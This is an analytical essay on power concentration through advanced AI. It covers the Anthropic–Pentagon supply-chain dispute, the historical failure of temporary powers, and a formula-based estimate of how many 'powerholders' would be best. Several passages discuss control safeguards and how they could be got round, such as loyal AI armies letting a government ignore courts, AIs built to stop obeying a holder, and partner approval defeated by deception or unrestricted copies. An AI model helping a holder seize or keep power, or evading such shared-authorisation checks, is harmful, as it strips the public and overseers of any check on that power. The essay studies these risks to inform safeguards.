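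The economist Kaushik Basu observes in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that the only use of atomic bombs in war came while the United States had a monopoly on them. This is some evidence that having rivals encourages restraint, but it is weaker than it sounds, because the United States was already fighting a world war in August 1945 and used no atomic bombs in the four years of monopoly that followed. Still, Japan could not retaliate in kind, and since 1949 any country thinking of using the bomb has had to consider whether another nuclear state might respond.

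### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how a state can act against an AI company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the American government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Mukunda, in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column in Bulgarian translation, describes the two sides as at war over fully autonomous weapons.

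On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the designation still stood in mid-November.

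The case supports the view that a company would struggle to overcome its own government. The court's reasoning also addresses a real danger, since a supplier able to alter the army's AI could give it secret loyalties. But Anthropic was asking for limits on two uses of AI that would make it easier for a leader to seize power: autonomous weapons, which replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and mass surveillance, which helps find opponents. By insisting on these limits, Anthropic acted somewhat like a reluctant general, and the government treated that reluctance as a defect in the product.

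Companies are a weak check on the state because the state can buy from someone else. If each of three suppliers had an independent 50% chance of refusing an abusive contract, all three would refuse only one time in eight. Each would also know that it might lose the business by refusing and still not prevent the abuse. A law banning the abusive use would apply whether or not suppliers were willing to refuse, though someone would still have to enforce it against the government.

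The state also uses its power over companies unevenly. The government was strict about its own access to AI, but four days after the appeals court's ruling, the White House accord left AI companies to police themselves on public safety, as Görgen notes.

Mukunda gives the British East India Company as an example of a company that no state restrained. It ruled much of India with an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's own. After it gained the right to tax Bengal, it raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. A state can eventually bring a company under control, but the company may first buy influence over the state. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned East India Company shares or took its money, and Britain took over the company's territory and army only after the Indian uprising of 1857.

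When Britain nationalised the East India Company, power passed from one distant ruler to another, and Indians still did not control their government. A government that took over the leading AI companies would likewise remove one danger without settling who would check the government. Courts, legislatures and elections do that now, and all of them rely on officials to carry out their decisions. In the Pentagon case, both sides went to court and accepted that the ruling mattered. A government whose police and army were loyal AIs could ignore a ruling it disliked.

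James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American constitution, doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", would restrain people who wanted power. Like Madison, Ball prefers to balance power against power. Ball does not conclude that everyone should have everything, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be out of balance. In practice, a balance might mean that the courts and the legislature each had their own AI, chips and technical staff, so they did not have to rely on the executive to tell them what its systems were doing.

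Allied governments could be another check. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a CBS interview in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked whether he would give the technology to the government. He thought a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He favoured joint oversight by several democracies, which he said would take years to arrange. Obsolete objects that this leaves out the question of whether to build AGI at all, which it says Amodei has already decided for everyone else.

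### Whether temporary power would be given up

Most proposals for concentrating power describe it as temporary. The holder would use a pivotal act to end the immediate danger and then let others decide the long-term future, or, in Forethought's proposal, an interim coalition would be bound to renegotiate. The risk is that whoever held the power could later change their mind when nobody was able to object.

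Time limits on a ruler's power have failed once the ruler controlled the people who were supposed to enforce them. Dictators in the early Roman republic held office for at most six months and usually stepped down on time. The limit held for centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar had armies that were loyal to them personally. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it for four years. By the time the law was due to expire, parliament had no opposition members left. It renewed the law in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

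South Africa is a more hopeful case. It built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, before white minority rule ended. The foreign threat was fading, and the government may not have wanted its successors to inherit the weapons. Like the United States in Intelsat, it gave up something that was already becoming less valuable to it. A growing AI lead would instead become more valuable to its holder.

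A selfish holder of concentrated power is more likely to give it up if it fears being removed or if stepping down becomes more attractive. Suppose that keeping power is worth 100 to the holder, returning to an ordinary share is worth 60, and trying to keep power and failing is worth 0. The holder steps down only if it thinks others have more than a 40% chance of removing it. If an amnesty and a comfortable retirement raise the value of stepping down to 80, the threshold falls to 20%. But if others have no chance of removing it, no retirement worth less than 100 will persuade it.

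The holder is therefore more likely to give up power if others keep real power throughout, including troops, chips and capable models that the holder cannot switch off. The holder is also more likely to do so if it expects to be safe afterwards, but promises of amnesty are hard to believe because the new rulers could break them, which is Fearon's commitment problem with the roles reversed.

The risk also depends on whether power lapses or continues by default. Suppose five independent bodies vote on it, each with a 70% chance of siding with the holder. The power survives 17% of the time if all five must vote to renew it, but 99.8% of the time if all five must vote to end it. For this reason, constitutions usually treat emergency powers more like the first case, though the German example shows that a renewal vote offers no protection once the voters are no longer independent.

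AI could help enforce an expiry date on concentrated power. Designers could build systems that stop obeying the holder on a certain date, or that require several parties to authorise any major action. *Extreme power concentration* suggests such shared authorisation, as well as AIs with different allegiances that check one another. These safeguards would work only if the holder could not retrain the systems or replace them with unrestricted copies, so someone else would have to control part of the hardware.

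A short period of concentrated power is safer than a long one because leaders change. If each new leader has a 10% chance of being someone who would refuse to hand over power, a period that spans five leaders has a 41% chance of including at least one. But people who favour temporary concentration often want it to allow time for reflection, which requires a longer period. Seth Herd suggests that the coalition eventually hand control to an AI with good values. This would end the succession problem, but nobody could reverse the transfer if the values turned out to be wrong.

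All of these arrangements are much easier to make before the holder gains its advantage, while it still needs other people's money, chips and consent, and they can demand conditions in return. Afterwards, the holder would have to impose those conditions on itself.

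## How many holders would be best

A sole holder of the technology may never give power back. If billions of people could each cause mass destruction, at least one of them probably would. The best number of holders may therefore lie in between. In April 2026, Forethought tried to estimate this number in *The value of moral diversity* and arrived at roughly ten thousand to a million.

Forethought counts "powerholders", people whose values help determine what happens to the world's resources. A large fortune or a vote that matters can make someone a powerholder without enabling them to attack anyone. The estimate covers only how good the long-run future would be, and is based on the assumption that powerholders differ from one another about as much as two randomly chosen living people do.

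### Four kinds of holder

In Forethought's model, AI has advanced very quickly and the holders bid at auction for the resources of space. They are of four kinds:

- Benefactors want to fill as much of the universe as possible with varied, flourishing beings. Forethought calls them "bodhisattvas", after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others.
- Incompatible holders ("rivals" in the essay) also want vast resources, but for aims that leave no room for the benefactors', such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
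- Easygoing holders ("easygoers") want a pleasant future in the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe.
- Destroyers ruin the future for everyone, for example by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. Some want this, and others are reckless enough to threaten it in order to extort concessions.

Nearly all holders are easygoing, and their demand raises the price of nearby resources while distant galaxies stay cheap. Forethought also expects people with easily satisfied wants to prefer safe resources near Earth to risky ones further out. The few benefactors and incompatible holders therefore divide the distant galaxies between them. Since most of the universe is far away, the fraction of the future's possible value that is achieved roughly equals the benefactors' share of what these two groups own. With three benefactors and one incompatible holder,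 it would be 75%.

The model sets a demanding standard for benefactors, so they are rare. *No easy eutopia* treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so a few mistakes can remove most of it. If ten factors each reach 80% of their best level, the product is about 11% of the best possible value.

Forethought roughly estimates that between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good. Of these, 10 to 50% would reflect on their values in the right way, and 1 to 100% of those who did would start from the right moral intuitions. Multiplying the three ranges gives between one person in a million and one in four who meet all three conditions. "Right" here means the moral view the essay's author would endorse after reflection, so a reader with different values would count different people as benefactors.

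### Deriving the best number

Let p be the rate of benefactors and q the rate of incompatible holders. Whenever at least one holder of either kind exists, each of them is a benefactor with probability p/(p + q), so the benefactors' average share is p/(p + q) too. If neither kind exists, nobody does anything very valuable with the distant galaxies, and the value is close to zero. Among N holders, the chance that at least one of either kind exists is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. Without destroyers, the expected value is therefore

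p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

At first, each additional holder raises the chance that at least one is a benefactor. Once at least one holder almost certainly wants the distant galaxies, adding more makes the outcome less variable but no better on average.

A single destroyer sets the value to zero. If destroyers occur at a low rate d, the expected value is very nearly

(1 − d)^N × p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

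Forethought sets both p and q at one in ten thousand in an example without destroyers. The table's other two columns extend that example and are illustrations, not Forethought's results. One sets d at one in a million, and the other averages over Forethought's range for d, from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, with each order of magnitude equally likely.

| Holders | No destroyers | d = 1 in a million | d anywhere in Forethought's range |
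|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

If one holder in a million is a destroyer, the expected value peaks at 0.48 with about 26,500 holders. A population of that size has only a 0.5% chance of containing neither a benefactor nor an incompatible holder. A new holder has a two-in-ten-thousand chance of being one or the other, so its chance of being the first of either is about one in a million, the same as its chance of being a destroyer.

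Averaging over the whole range of d moves the peak to about 18,000 holders. That is close to Forethought's turning point of about 10,000, beyond which its author expects additional holders to do more harm than good.

Adding holders raises the expected value most when there are few of them. Going from ten holders to ten thousand raises it from 0.001 to 0.43, while going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand changes it very little. Forethought therefore thinks preventing a coup by a small group is more important than preventing milder concentration, such as growing wealth inequality.

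### The benefit of having equals

Moving from one holder to tens or hundreds may also improve the holders' values. A dictator with a decisive strategic advantage would have advisers who depended on the dictator for everything and had little reason to argue, whereas holders with equal power could disagree freely. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first ten to a hundred holders, or from having several like-minded groups instead of one. The benefit disappears if the holders talk only to friends and flattering AIs instead of one another.

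Some readers of early drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) thought that even a global dictator, under the right conditions, would work out what is truly valuable and pursue it, without needing others of equal power. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, even if the dictator has superintelligent help. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong.

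Long reflection may also drive people apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If moral reflection works this way, a single holder's conclusions depend heavily on where that person began.

A larger group is more likely to include someone who would argue for a rare moral view that the others would accept if somebody developed it properly. People without power could argue for it too, but they might lack access to the best AI or fear offending the people they depend on.

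Forethought thinks this benefit stops growing at about ten thousand holders. Among that many, at least one would probably tell an AI to build the strongest version of every known moral view and invent new ones. Forethought guesses that between one holder in ten and one in ten thousand would do this. If one in a hundred would, 300 holders are enough for a 95% chance of including such a person, but if only one in ten thousand would, the same chance requires 30,000.

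### How much the answer depends on guesses

Forethought reached its overall range by weighing these effects against one another. Adding holders helps in the search for benefactors up to somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million, and increases the gains from jointly funding goods that everyone values a little up to about a million. The risk of destroyers lowers the best number towards ten thousand, but Forethought gives this risk less weight because it thinks one person is unlikely to be able to ruin the universe. Other holders would probably see the danger coming, and could demand verifiable promises before letting anyone leave the solar system.

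The formula shows how uncertain this range is. The next table gives the best number of holders for different rates, assuming that benefactors and incompatible holders are equally common. All the rates for benefactors and destroyers are within Forethought's ranges.

| Benefactors | Destroyers 1 in 100 million | Destroyers 1 in a million | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 26 | 19 | 13 |
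| 1 in 100 | 720 | 490 | 260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49,500 | 26,500 | 5,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 million | 550,000 | 9,900 |

The best number of holders runs from 13 to 2.7 million. Across these ranges, how rare benefactors are usually matters more than how rare destroyers are, and is also harder to study. Historians can look for people who tried to cause mass death, but nobody can observe what people would want after superintelligent advice and millions of years of simulated reflection.

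If incompatible holders are much more common than benefactors, the case for a large population fails. Forethought assumes the two rates are probably within a factor of a thousand of each other, because both kinds of people care about distant galaxies. But a rough guess in Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay implies that about one person in ten will end up with aims that can absorb unlimited resources. They think superintelligent advice could give more people such aims, and that the very rich may turn to whichever of their wants is hardest to satisfy.

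If benefactors are still one in ten thousand, any number of holders could then achieve at most about 0.001, and roughly 110 would be enough to reach that. Forethought acknowledges that a few benefactors add little when more than a tenth of holders are incompatible, and in that case it relies on holders pooling their money for shared goods instead.

The model also gives benefactors and incompatible holders equal resources on average. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) examines whether good values are inherently disadvantaged in competition with other value systems, such as "locust-like" ones. Forethought uses the locust image for holders who value expanding through space as fast as possible.

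If each incompatible holder acquired ten times as much as each benefactor and there were no destroyers, the expected value would be 0.27 with ten thousand holders and only 0.10 with a hundred thousand. More holders make the outcome worse in this case because benefactors do well mainly when they happen to face no competition.

### Holders are not a random sample

The people most likely to gain great power are unlike people chosen at random. nonplus estimates that the main ways fewer than 25 people could take control involve heads of government and leaders of AI companies. Such people may be unusually ruthless, and if they seize power together, they probably know one another and think alike.

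At Forethought's rates, twenty-five randomly chosen holders would achieve an expected value of 0.0025, but twenty-five with identical values would count as a single draw, worth 0.0001. A small group is therefore even less promising than the formula suggests.

If ten thousand holders come in groups of a hundred who share the same values, they provide only a hundred independent draws, and the expected value falls from 0.43 to 0.01. This grouping also raises the best number of holders. If either everyone in a group would destroy the world or nobody would, the best number rises from 26,500 to about 2.7 million. If individuals can turn destructive by themselves, it rises only to about 550,000, where the expected value is 0.19.

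Careful selection could improve on a random draw. If someone could choose a thousand holders so that one in a thousand was a benefactor, with the other rates unchanged, the expected value would be 0.61, more than any number of randomly chosen holders could achieve. But whoever made the selection would have more power than the holders, and a ruler could choose loyal allies and call them benefactors.

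### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that value increases in proportion to resources, so getting half of the universe for certain is worth the same as a 50% chance of getting all of it and a 50% chance of getting nothing. Forethought's author thinks that the correct moral view may instead have diminishing returns, which would probably strengthen the case for more holders. For example, if value is the square root of the benefactors' share and destroyers are one in a million, ten thousand holders achieve 0.51 and a hundred thousand achieve 0.64, whereas the two were almost equal in the original calculation. The larger population does better because its benefactors are much less likely to end up with nothing.

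The outcome can also be worse than zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about a holder who demands resources from others by threatening to create something those others consider terrible. If holders spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, and good and bad outcomes count equally, the value of the future falls by about two percentage points. If bad outcomes count a hundred times as much as good ones, the future becomes worse than nothing.

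More holders may mean more threats, and more ordinary wars, which the model also omits. *Advantages of moral diversity*, an older philosophical defence of moral disagreement, warns that unchecked diversity can lead to chaos and conflict. It argues that people with different ethical outlooks can still cooperate even if they interpret their common principles differently, as long as those principles shape their habits and institutions.

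Institutions also determine whether rare benefactors can achieve anything. In the auction, one benefactor among ten thousand holders can buy a distant galaxy that nobody else wants. Under majority rule, the same person has one vote in ten thousand, and the majority could ban a project just because they don't value it. A government that can tax everyone to pay for shared goods therefore needs limits that protect unusual projects.

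The formula does not account for legitimacy. Taken literally, it ranks 26,500 randomly chosen rulers far above a democracy of eight billion people, because it treats every voter as potentially able to destroy the universe. The Forethought paper describes extreme concentration as unfair and many of the ways to achieve it as illegitimate. After accounting for these objections and the special character of people who seize power, the paper's best guess for the ideal number is above the range of ten thousand to a million.

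The formula also does not account for correcting mistakes. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* expects people who gain power through AI to entrench themselves. If ten thousand holders did so, later generations could not replace them, however good the original selection was.

Defenders of pivotal acts think the emergency has to be dealt with first, and *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* adds that design by committee would go badly. This argument is about how many people should act in a crisis, so it is compatible with Forethought's numbers if the few who act share power widely afterwards.

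### When one destroyer is not enough

The upper limit on the number of holders comes entirely from the assumption that a single destroyer always succeeds. If defences stop most destroyers, d falls in proportion. The following figures again use rates of one in ten thousand for benefactors and incompatible holders, and one in a million for destroyers.

| Chance that a destroyer succeeds | Best number of holders | Expected value with 10,000 | Expected value with 1 million |
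|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 26,500 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10 | 38,000 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100 | 49,500 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

With good defences, having too many holders does almost no harm. Good defences make hardly any difference with ten thousand holders, because a group of that size probably includes no destroyer anyway. The same figures apply if every destroyer succeeds but ruins only a tenth or a hundredth of the remaining value.

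The number of holders may affect how well defence works. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that making AI widely available is the best way to give defenders the tools to secure their own systems. In the model, this would remove the upper limit if each destroyer's chance of success fell at least as fast as the number of holders grew. For example, ten times as many holders would have to make each destroyer at least ten times less likely to succeed.

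That condition is hard to meet, because many organisations adopt defences slowly and an engineered pathogen may be hard to stop. Naam says he would reconsider if he came to believe an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. He and Forethought therefore disagree more about how much damage one misused system could do than about the value of spreading power.

Many people can also share power without all of them having the means of destruction. A million people could own shares in an AI project and vote on its aims, while only a hundred could operate its most dangerous systems. If only those hundred can cause mass destruction, the expected value with a million powerholders rises from 0.18 to 0.50.

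The hundred operators would then be in a good position to take over, so the others would need a way to restrain them. One option is to require a randomly assigned partner to approve every dangerous action. Even if all million powerholders were operators, the chance that any destroyer had another destroyer as a partner would be about one in two million. This protection would fail if a destroyer could deceive the partner, choose a different one or run a copy of the system that needed no approval.
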